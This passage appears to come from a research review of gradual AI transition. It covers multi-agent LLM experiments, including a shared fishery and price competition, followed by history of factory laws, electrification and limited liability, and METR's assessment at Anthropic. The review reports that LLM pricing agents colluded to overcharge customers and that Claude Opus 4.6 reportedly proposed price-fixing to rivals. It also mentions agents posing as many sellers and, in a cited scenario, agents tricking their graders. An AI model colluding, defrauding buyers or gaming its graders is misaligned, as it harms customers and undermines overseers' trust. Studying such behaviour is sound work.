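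Jedlička also finds the usual scenario too uniform across countries. The European Union has strong labour protections and welfare systems, China's ruling party controls both companies and public debate, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. AI will probably spread at different speeds in each, and people might lose influence in one place and keep it in another. These differences weaken the claim that disempowerment would be global, and they would let countries copy whatever worked elsewhere.

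The differences might not last if keeping people in charge is expensive. If one country grows by 5% a year and a less cautious rival by 10%, the rival's economy will double relative to the cautious country's in about 15 years. The cautious country might then abandon its rules out of fear, or it might keep them, especially if nuclear weapons protect it as well as Fearon believes. Jedlička does not predict a happy ending and allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before a revolt, which the authorities might suppress.

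### Signs that would separate the two sides

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how far AI has replaced people in economic, cultural and political life. Mohseni would track how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips, power and other needs. These measures would show how much leverage people still had. But a fall in wages as a share of national income would not settle the dispute, because Goldstein and Salib also think that could happen. The disagreement is about what governments and companies would do next.

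| What to watch | If people are losing control | If democracies are correcting the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to citizens | They rise after unrest and shrink when it fades | They keep pace with lost wages in quiet years too |
| Rules for AI companies | Popular measures fail whenever the largest companies object | Governments continue to tax, fine and break up large companies |
| Human decisions | Officials cannot overrule AI systems without halting services | Officials overrule them regularly and services continue |
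| Ownership | Shareholders win votes and lawsuits, but nothing changes | Companies change course when owners or courts tell them to |
| Differences between countries | Countries that protect human control fall behind and give up | Several different systems survive side by side |

If power were only becoming concentrated, as Davidson expects, most of the left-hand column would come true for ordinary people, but the richest owners and highest officials would still get what they want. Everyone would be losing control only if those owners and officials were also failing to get what they want.

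Good results in the next few years would be weaker evidence than they seemed, because governments still need most of their citizens. Places where AI has already replaced most workers will be the most informative. If governments there still hold elections they might lose, and obey the results, Goldstein and Salib will have evidence that the history of industrialization cannot provide.

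## Experiments, role-playing games and expert surveys

Researchers can test weaker versions of some claims about how powerful AI systems would treat contracts, property and one another. They put several language models into a small simulated economy and let them fish, trade or set prices. The results give some idea of what makes cooperation between AI agents last, and whether having many agents stops them from colluding in ways that harm everyone else.

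### A shared fishery

The best-known of these simulations is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

The five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they take 12 each, 40 tons remain and grow to 80, then 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month there are too few fish for each agent to take 12 tons. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirms that all five agents in a run use the same model.

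A group succeeded if it sustained its resource for 12 months. GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 7, and most models never did. Communication helped, since overuse rose by about 22% when Piatti and colleagues stopped the four most successful models from talking.

Some of the failures came more from bad forecasting than from greed. Groups lasted four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. But when a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle on a limit, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they had no way to force it.

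### Laws that the agents write

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm let newer agents propose laws, written as short computer programs, that limited catches, moved savings between members or expelled someone. Software tested each proposal and showed its immediate effects before the agents voted. Any law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round.

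Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, or 35 for the group, and starved once its catch and savings ran out. Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each under every condition. These are the shares of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving:

| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
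| Shrinking | falls to 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Too small | falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help only when there was plenty for everyone, and even that improvement was not statistically significant after Rehm's correction for six comparisons.

In the smallest fishery, 28 units would have fed four agents, so expelling one member early enough could have saved the others. The agents saw this, and across all three fisheries about 17% of their proposals would have expelled a member named in the preview. Only 1.6% of those proposals passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

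Rehm then replayed votes on a single expulsion law, changing only a few details. The law won approval 8% of the time when the preview named an immediate victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no victim. Letting voters read the full program did not close the gap. Savings worked better than sacrificing members. When groups started with 100 units in a common treasury, 11 of 40 runs succeeded in the smallest fishery, and 10 of those kept all five members.

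If legislatures behave at all similarly, rules that will hurt somebody are easier to pass before anyone knows who it will be. That favours passing such rules in the early years of a gradual transition, when there is also more to share. But the software enforced every law perfectly, so the experiment tested only whether agents can agree on a law, not whether very capable agents would obey one they could evade.

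### Contracts, reputation and repeated dealings

Several arguments about AI and property depend on which arrangements make selfish agents cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four such arrangements. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points in four games where a player can gain by cheating. In the simplest game, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

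The scores below run from 0%, the payoff if everyone cheats, to 100%, the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | One game, with no consequences afterwards | 7% |
| Reputation | A new partner each round, whose recent record is visible | 32% |
| Repetition | The same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediator | Players may hand their choice to a program whose plan is public | 70% |
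| Contract | Players vote on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

Contracts can work here as they do in Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale, by giving each party a better outcome from honesty than from cheating. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which successful models displaced unsuccessful ones, this competition strengthened cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts, raising average scores to about 99% or more in each case. It weakened cooperation when there was no suitable institution.

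These results support the case for giving AIs enforceable contracts. They give less support to Assadi's argument that AIs would stop trusting an AI that robbed people, because that argument relies on reputation, the weakest of the four arrangements. Adding the records of a partner's earlier partners lowered the score further, to 23%. Agents punished known cheats heavily, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. More capable models may use reputations better. In theory, all four arrangements can support full cooperation, but universal cheating is also an equilibrium.

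### When cooperation hurts everyone else

Cooperation saves a fishery, but it raises prices when sellers do it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell similar products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

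Competition should have brought the price to about $1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would have charged $1.92. Over 21 runs, the agents settled well above the competitive price and earned close to monopoly profits. When told in a different prompt that undercutting a rival sells more, they still charged about $1.69. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, after two years of AI progress, and the average price was still well above the competitive level, at $1.79.

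The prospect of retaliation was part of why the agents charged high prices. When the researchers rewound a run and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged more. The agents formed something like a cartel without any person intending it, which makes it hard to say who is legally responsible.

Agents that can talk to each other may go further. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed to its rivals that they all charge the same prices, and later noted that its coordination had worked. Communication helps agents keep harmful agreements, such as overcharging customers, as well as useful ones, such as protecting a lake.

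The information that pricing agents see can also affect the prices they set. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of an identical product, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Older pricing algorithms usually end up charging little more than cost in this market, though some need millions of rounds to do so. Language models that saw the rival's past prices and set a new price every round kept prices high, while models that received only summaries and revised their pricing every 25 rounds moved towards cost. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other stayed just below it, and both charged more than cost. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions would miss much of what causes these differences.

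### Do more sellers prevent collusion?

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They put two to five copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model into a similar market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each number of sellers. They compared all the resulting prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price should fall as sellers are added. The last two columns adjust for this using the demand formula from Fish and colleagues, which gives the same benchmarks as the paper for two sellers.

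| Sellers | Final price | Above $1.47 | Competitive price for this many sellers | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Going from two sellers to three made matters worse, but larger numbers weakened collusion considerably, though they did not quite restore competition. Four sellers took more than twice as long as three to settle on a price, and five never settled, which Keppo and colleagues count as the end of collusion. If the formula carries over, customers of the five sellers still paid about 15% too much. They may have paid more, because the $1.51 is an average of the lowest price on offer in the last round.

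Some differences between sellers also reduced collusion. The 22% markup fell to 10% when one of the two agents sought only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had no access to the other's past prices. Pairing a language model with an older learning algorithm prevented stable collusion. With models of different sizes, the markup was still 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. This suggests that unequal AI developers may not keep one another in check.

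The protection that diversity provides may also shrink as models improve. With GPT-5-mini, two similar agents charged 57% above the competitive price. The markup was still 36% when one agent pursued only immediate profit and 42% when one could not see its rival's prices. Each figure comes from only five runs. Telling two similar agents not to collude brought their price down almost to cost, but firms that profit from high prices have little reason to give that instruction, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether they had.

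Agents can also collude in ways that prices alone do not reveal. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that could sell several products divided the market between them, so each faced less competition. The number of sellers may also be misleading. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a single agent posing as many independent sellers, a fraud that is very easy for a language model because it can write as many different listings as it likes. The same study also found that agents undercut one another until they sold below cost.

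### Marketplaces with hundreds of agents

Having many sellers protects buyers only if buyers, or the agents shopping for them, compare offers. Microsoft researchers tested this in a simulated market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, *Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). Each customer wanted particular dishes or services, plus features such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched, asked businesses for details and paid for one offer. The researchers measured customer welfare, which is the value of satisfied requests minus the prices paid.

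When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search tool, going from 3 results to 100 reduced welfare by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to take the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good ones. In such a market, businesses would compete on speed and neglect quality.

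A market can also start with many sellers and end up with few. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used GPT-5.1 agents in trades where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as in car repair. When the agents met only once, the market largely broke down. Over repeated rounds, prices fell and buyers returned, but they focused mainly on price, which allowed widespread fraud. Reputation reduced the fraud only slightly. Single sellers attracted the vast majority of customers without attacking rivals or buying them up.

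Newer models have since surpassed the shopping assistants tested in these marketplaces, so the particular mistakes may not last. The results still show that having many participants is not enough to keep a market competitive.

### People playing out the race

Rehm could hold the same vote hundreds of times and change one detail, which is how an experiment identifies a cause. Nobody can do that with governments or the heads of AI companies. Role-playing games are a partial substitute, because people make the decisions and can try moves that no programmer anticipated. But every session has different players and takes a different course, so it is hard to tell what caused the outcome.

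*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from many sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about possible AI futures. Roughly half of the sessions were unpaid, and the rest were for paying clients. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity, now manages the game, partly to raise awareness of the risks of AI.

Even if players raced in every session, this would be weak evidence that real leaders would. Participants know before they start that the game is about an AI race. They risk neither money nor lives, and they can sign or break a treaty within an afternoon, without answering to a parliament or shareholders and without years of past dealings with the other side. People who volunteer or pay to play are also unlikely to be typical of decision-makers. Such games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan, such as an agreement that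 nobody has worked out how to verify, than for estimating how often a race would happen.

### What foreign-policy experts expect

A survey can at least measure how far informed people disagree. Brandt and Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected 362 responses between April and June 2026 for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. They recruited respondents from the Council's members and a network of similar institutes abroad.

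Respondents used a slider to show how widely they expected the ability to build frontier AI to be spread in 2035, from two or three actors at one end to dozens at the other. 54% leaned towards wide distribution and 46% towards concentration, with only 10% choosing a position near the middle. The average answer would therefore describe a future that few respondents expected.

Age explains part of the split. Only 32% of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. The oldest group made up 41% of the respondents who gave their age. Among the rest, about 57% expected concentration, so the narrow majority for wide distribution depends on the oldest group. The sample was also 84% North American, and only 39% rated themselves as familiar with technical developments in AI.

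The question doesn't quite fit the debate about gradual progress. Even the answer describing the most concentration does not mean that one actor dominates, because a world with two or three evenly matched developers would still be multipolar. The question also didn't cover how fast AI would advance before 2035.

The answers about institutions are more relevant to whether institutions would use the time that gradual progress gives them. The average forecast for 2035 was 32 on a scale where 100 meant that all major countries followed common, enforced rules. Only 5% of respondents thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. More than 70% thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 60% thought an accident with national security or public safety consequences would concentrate capabilities. If they are right, a serious accident is the event most likely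 to produce common rules, but it could also reduce the number of developers.

These respondents know foreign policy well, but nobody has a record of correct forecasts about a world with AI far beyond today's.

### A gradual, dispersed future on paper

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), explores how events might lead to one another rather than making a forecast. Its five scenarios combine fast or gradual progress with centralised or decentralised development, and each has two endings. In the fast scenarios, AI automates AI research. The gradual, decentralised scenario is called Plateau.

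In Plateau, companies run short of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investment dries up. Progress levels off by late 2026. Smaller, cheaper models spread, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

The hopeful ending is close to what gradualists expect. In it, a last huge training run disappoints, and by 2029 AI is just another widely available tool. Most people have time to adjust. Doctors learn to check AI diagnoses against their own judgement, and large organisations strengthen their defences as cybercrime rises.

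In the other ending, the training run succeeds. Four months later, an open-weight company releases a rival model with safeguards meant to stop people retraining it for harmful purposes. Campaigners call for regulation, but governments hold back because open models are useful in public services and ageing societies want cheaper healthcare. By December 2027 a research group has broken the safeguards, and criminals use the altered models to attack small firms and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of large models, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

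The pace of AI progress and the number of competing developers are much the same in both endings until that training run. Afterwards, a close competitor spreads a dangerous capability within months, before governments are willing to act. A short lag between developers prevents any one company from dominating, but it also leaves less time to write rules.

The story illustrates a possible mechanism but does not show how likely it is. CFG chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought and gives no probabilities for the endings. The levelling-off it imagined for late 2026 has not happened. More importantly, "gradual" in Plateau means that AI stalls well short of doing most human work. The scenario therefore leaves out the case gradualists most need to defend, in which AI keeps improving step by step until it far exceeds human ability and many developers still have it.

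## How institutions adapted to earlier technologies

History can show how long real legislatures take to respond to a new technology, which experiments and games cannot. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, draw on that history in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They call those technologies normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

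### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages, each limited by different factors. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and depends on computing power and on researchers' willingness to explore unfashionable ideas. Application turns a method into a product, which takes longer where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned board games within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not gather experience by putting unsafe cars on the road.

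Adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work, is usually slowest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further where decisions have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for example in criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody could know early enough for a warning to be useful.

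If AI's effects depend on how fast people adopt it, institutions have decades to adjust even if capabilities jump. Narayanan and Kapoor are also fairly unworried about races between companies. They note that steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because no regulator has authority over rival states.

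Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position that November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of social transformation will depend more on human and organisational change. The 2025 essay had treated the speed of invention as largely irrelevant, while the new one takes seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. The three plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The three see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended research and its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check.

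Kapoor and colleagues call the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle "technological determinism". They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials would delay AI-designed drugs, for instance, they ask how to speed trials up. Their position has a tension, because some of the obstacles that reformers would remove to speed up AI's benefits also give everyone else time to adjust.

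Four earlier cases give some idea of how long adjustment takes:

| Technology | Starting point | Early stage | Main change | Years from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in American factories | Power on sale, 1882 | Under 5% of factory drive, 1899 | Just over half, 1919 | 37 |
| British textile mills | First rural mills, 1769 | First protective law, 1802 | Paid inspectors, 1833 | 64 |
| British railways and other large ventures | First intercity railway, 1830 | Simple company registration, 1844 | General limited liability, 1855 | 25 |
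| Aircraft in the United States | First powered flight, 1903 | Federal right of flight, 1926 | Supreme Court ruling, 1946 | 43 |

The starting points are partly a matter of choice. For example, limited liability took 86 years to arrive if the count starts from James Watt's 1769 steam engine patent.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example, electrification, from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison built his first power stations in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Yet David (1990) found that in 1899 electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

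In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long steel shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) traces the slow change from this arrangement to a separate motor for each machine. At first, owners mostly used electric motors to drive sections of the old shafting, so the factory's layout stayed the same and they gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and change one department without stopping the rest.

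Even when manufacturers knew about the better design, replacing a steam-age plant that still worked was usually unprofitable, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Conditions changed after about 1914. Electricity became much cheaper, partly because individual towns no longer controlled the utilities, which could then build regional networks. Industrial wages rose 50–70% relative to other prices as mass immigration from Europe ended, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new plants. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital, which had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

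The delay mostly meant lost output and wages. The loss was spread thinly across everyone, so few people had reason to campaign for faster change. Competition seems to have helped, or at least not to have kept useful knowledge secret, since Henry Ford openly explained his production methods and other manufacturers copied them. Countries also learned from one another, and later adopters could avoid many of the pioneers' mistakes. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones.

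David and Wright warned against using this history to predict how fast computers would spread. Similar statistics could be a coincidence, and future policies and business decisions would affect the pace. The same warning applies to AI. Electrification shows that a slow spread is possible, but that is not enough to conclude that AI will take 40 years.

### Factory laws and the mill owners' quarrel

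Parliament's delay in enforcing factory regulation hurt children working in British textile mills. Many early mills relied on pauper children from workhouses, who received food and lodging but no wages. The 1802 Act did little for them in practice, but *Origins of the Factory Acts* points out that later reformers could use it to argue that Parliament had already accepted the principle of regulation. Another Act in 1831 limited everyone under 18 to 12 hours a day, again with no means of enforcement. Parliament did not create paid inspectors until 1833, 31 years after the 1802 Act.

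Four factory inspectors were responsible for 4,000 mills, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*. If each had visited a different mill every working day, a full round would have taken more than three years. Carolyn Tuttle, an economic historian at Lake Forest College, says that fines were small compared with what children earned for their employers and families.

Official figures still made the law look like a quick success. Inspectors counted 56,000 children under 13 in textile factories in 1835 and 33,000 in 1838. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) checked the 1851 census against the records of two cotton firms and found that the census missed about a third of the child workers. After correcting for this, the paper estimates that at least 58,000 children under 13 worked in textiles in 1851.

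Part of the push for the 1833 Factory Act came from outside the industry. The struggle over parliamentary reform had made change seem possible, and campaigners against slavery supplied a comparison with slavery that embarrassed mill owners. Owners said they needed child labour to keep their prices competitive, which discouraged any one of them from giving it up alone. But their rivalry also divided them when Parliament debated the law.

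Economist Howard Marvel's *Factory Regulation* (1977) argued that large manufacturers wanted the Factory Act because it would raise their smaller rivals' costs. The big mills mostly ran on steam, while smaller water-powered mills employed more children and needed long hours to make up for time lost to droughts and floods, according to *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) on the history blog Jane Takes On History. Toms and Shepherd's *Accounting and social conflict* (2017) also finds that owners split according to their technology. Sympathetic owners gave the reform movement figures on costs and profits, so opponents could not control what Parliament heard about the likely damage from reform.

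The two firms studied by You and Tertzakian complicate Marvel's account. Both were large and technically advanced, yet children made up about a fifth of the workforce in one of them around 1840, roughly twice the official national share. Such firms could afford the schools and shift systems that the law required. Perhaps large mills gained because they could comply more cheaply, even if they employed just as many children. Two firms are too few to show which explanation is right, but both explanations suggest a way for competition to produce regulation. Leading AI developers might likewise support rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow, which would bring laws sooner but leave fewer competitors.

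### Sixty years of slow wages

Factory laws did not decide how the gains from industrialisation would be shared, and workers waited even longer for wages to rise as fast as output. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 but real wages by only 12%. If wages had kept up with output, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30% more. Over the next 60 years output per worker grew by 90% and wages by 123%, contrary to what Marx had expected.

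In Allen's model, new machines raised the return on capital, so profits grew. Owners saved and invested much of that income, and once there was enough capital to match the new technology, wages began to rise with productivity. Employers and investors gained during the long wait, at workers' expense. Competition among employers for labour eventually helped workers, but only after decades of investment. Because new laws play no part in this explanation, it is poor evidence that institutions use the time they have to adapt.

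The size of the pause is disputed. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses newer figures, in which output per worker rose by about 38% and wages by 18%, leaving a shortfall of about 17% in 1840. Crafts also finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and that profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners' rents. The population was growing so fast that, judging by earlier experience, wages should have fallen sharply.

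If Crafts is right, workers' living standards rose slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly. The period would then be a weak precedent both for the fear that AI will enrich only its owners and for the belief that wages will eventually recover, because labour was not rapidly replaced during it.

### Limited liability for companies

Large industrial ventures needed more money than a few partners could usually supply, but investors could lose far more than they put in. If someone invested £100 in a partnership that failed owing £5,000 more than it owned, creditors could pursue that investor for the whole £5,000. With limited liability, the investor would lose only the £100.

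Before 1855, a company that wanted limited liability had to petition Parliament or the Board of Trade (Smith 2020, *Can moral ideas change company law?*). Railway promoters could pay for a private Act of Parliament. The delay in changing the law did more harm to smaller firms and co-operatives, which had less money and fewer connections in Parliament, and to investors ruined by a partner's debts.

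England's law on limited liability changed quickly after about thirty years of debate. *The origins of the 1855/6 introduction of general limited liability in England*, a doctoral thesis, describes a covert campaign that a solicitor, a shipowner and the politician Robert Lowe began in early 1853. Parliament passed a cautious Act in August 1855 for companies with at least 25 members, and within a year replaced it with the *Joint Stock Companies Act, 1856*. The new Act let any seven people form a limited company for any lawful purpose other than banking or insurance. Smith says this turned one of Europe's strictest systems of company law into one of its most liberal.

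Historians disagree about why Britain adopted limited liability. Smith emphasises the moral argument that fair competition required letting people choose how to organise a business. Bryer (1997), in *Mercantile Laws Commission of 1854 and the Political Economy of Limited Liability*, thinks the reform served wealthy people who wanted to invest. Under both explanations, competition between countries helped the reform, since campaigners could point to the United States, where limited companies were already common. The new law moved some of the risk from investors to creditors, and many of the first companies to register were dubious.

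Three decades passed between a law to protect mill children and the first paid inspectors, while Lowe's campaign for limited liability succeeded in under three years. Limited liability gave influential people something they wanted, and it needed no inspectors. Many rules for AI would have to restrain powerful companies, so the factory laws are probably the better guide to how long such rules would take.

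### Who owned the sky

An old maxim of the common law gave landowners everything above their land, up to the heavens. Taken literally, it made every flight a trespass against every landowner below. For two decades after the Wright brothers' first flight, pilots crossed private land while lawyers argued about whether this was legal. In 1926 Congress declared a public right to fly above minimum safe altitudes, but it remained unclear what landowners had lost and whether they were owed compensation.

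The Supreme Court dealt with both questions in United States v. Causby (1946). Thomas Lee Causby and his wife raised chickens beside an airport near Greensboro, North Carolina, which military aircraft began using in 1942. Bombers passed 67 feet above the house. About 150 chickens died, many by flying into walls in fright, and the Causbys gave up the business. Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the majority that the old doctrine had no place in the modern world, because every transcontinental flight would otherwise expose the operator to countless lawsuits. But landowners kept the airspace they could use in connection with their land. Flights low and frequent enough to interfere directly with that use were a taking of property, and the government had to pay for it.

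The delay did little harm to most landowners, who lost nothing they could have used. It mainly harmed the Causbys and other people near airports, who put up with the noise for years before they knew whether they had a claim. Military competition created their problem, but it also hastened agreement between governments over airspace. In 1919, just after a war in which aircraft had bombed cities, a convention in Paris recognised each state's sovereignty over the air above its territory, 27 years before the Supreme Court ruled on the Causbys' claim.

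This is the most encouraging of the four cases for people who expect property rights to adapt to AI. A court narrowed an ancient property right to the part that mattered and protected that part. It could do so because the government obeyed its own courts and because the public could have cheap air travel without taking anyone's farm. A compromise would be harder to find if AI systems or their owners wanted the land itself.

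### Could AI move faster?

Power stations and wires had to be built before electricity could spread, whereas a new AI model can reach billions of existing devices in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that availability is not the same as use, and that users need time to change their habits and learn to avoid the risks. The history of factory electrification supports their argument, since many owners had electric power for years but used it to turn the old shafts.

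This reply explains slow benefits better than it rules out fast harm. A hospital has to reorganise its work to get much out of AI, but a fraudster does not. If 500 million people had access to a dangerous capability and one in 100,000 misused it, 5,000 people would be misusing it while nearly every organisation was still planning. Narayanan and Kapoor would respond to this danger by building defences throughout society rather than restricting access, but those defences would have to be ready in time.

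AI might also do the adapting itself. Manufacturers needed decades of experiment to work out how to run an electric factory. A capable AI could perhaps design a comparable reorganisation for an insurance company in a week, then carry out much of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, that privacy limits what it will share, and that learning how people respond to a new policy or drug requires trying it on people. These are good reasons to expect delay in medicine and government, but weaker ones for businesses that consist mostly of software, where a new firm can start from nothing and take the old firm's customers.

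Britain's experience with electricity also supports the objection. Britain caught up quickly because others had already worked out what to do. If AI could work out good designs and pass them to everyone, every firm would be in Britain's position. But the Americans also waited because their old factories still made money, and good advice would not have changed that.

Officials may be harder to speed up. The first inspectors came 64 years after the first mills, which is longer than an official's whole career, so most of the people who learned from the early mistakes had retired by the time Parliament acted on them. With AI, the same officials might have to deal with several generations of technology before they understood the first. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every seven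 months. At that rate, it would grow about 380-fold during a five-year parliament.

Some rules come sooner. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new automatic halts on trading. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in self-driving cars partly because it lost its licence. In both cases, a regulator already existed, had legal powers and was watching the industry. The mills had no such regulator for 64 years. Many more institutions already exist for AI, which is a reason to expect shorter delays, at least for uses that resemble something an agency already supervises.

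In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) treat AI as another stage of a long Industrial Revolution. They compare it with markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganised relations between people on a vast scale. On this view, societies have been living through disorienting change for two centuries and have built institutions to cope with it. But those same institutions were slow to protect children who worked in mills, and Farrell and Shalizi say that the consequences of AI are impossible to predict.

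### Small differences and large divergence

An average lag can hide large differences between countries. Nagar and Eaves illustrate this with an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The Black Death killed 30–50% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, which made labour scarce and pushed wages up. This turned a modest difference between Eastern and Western European institutions into a very large one. Serfdom grew stronger in the East, where lords had enough power to hold wages down, while feudalism weakened in the West, where lords did not hold them down.

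Nagar and Eaves expect AI to have a similar effect, since governments start with different laws and access to computing power, and very different beliefs about what AI can do. When fake images and videos of real people became a problem, American social media platforms removed those reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations, because existing law covered only the copyright complaints. China passed rules specifically on such fakes in 2022, though it often applied them poorly.

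Electrification offers better-measured evidence for the same idea. British and American factories ended up about equally electrified, but productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright think schooling was one reason. American high schools were producing workers who could follow instructions and learn new routines, while British apprenticeships were declining without a comparable replacement. The depression and Britain's overvalued currency in the 1920s also make the comparison uneven.

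Past institutional adaptations did not always benefit most people. Western Europe's response to the plague looks successful, but serfdom in the East was also an adaptation, and it served the lords. Nagar and Eaves think countries will diverge most if AI advances fast and stays concentrated in a few of them. If it advances slowly and spreads widely, governments have time to copy whatever works elsewhere. Nagar and Eaves still expect some divergence in that case, and a government run for the benefit of a few people might use the extra time to copy institutions that serve those few.

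## The measured pace of progress and gaps between developers

By the end of 2026, researchers had measured how fast AI was advancing and how large the gaps between developers were, though AI companies hold most of the data and choose what to publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made the most complete outside assessment. Its staff worked inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

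### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about fifteen interviews with staff, as well as test scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, headcount and use of AI that Anthropic supplied. METR took no payment, though Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

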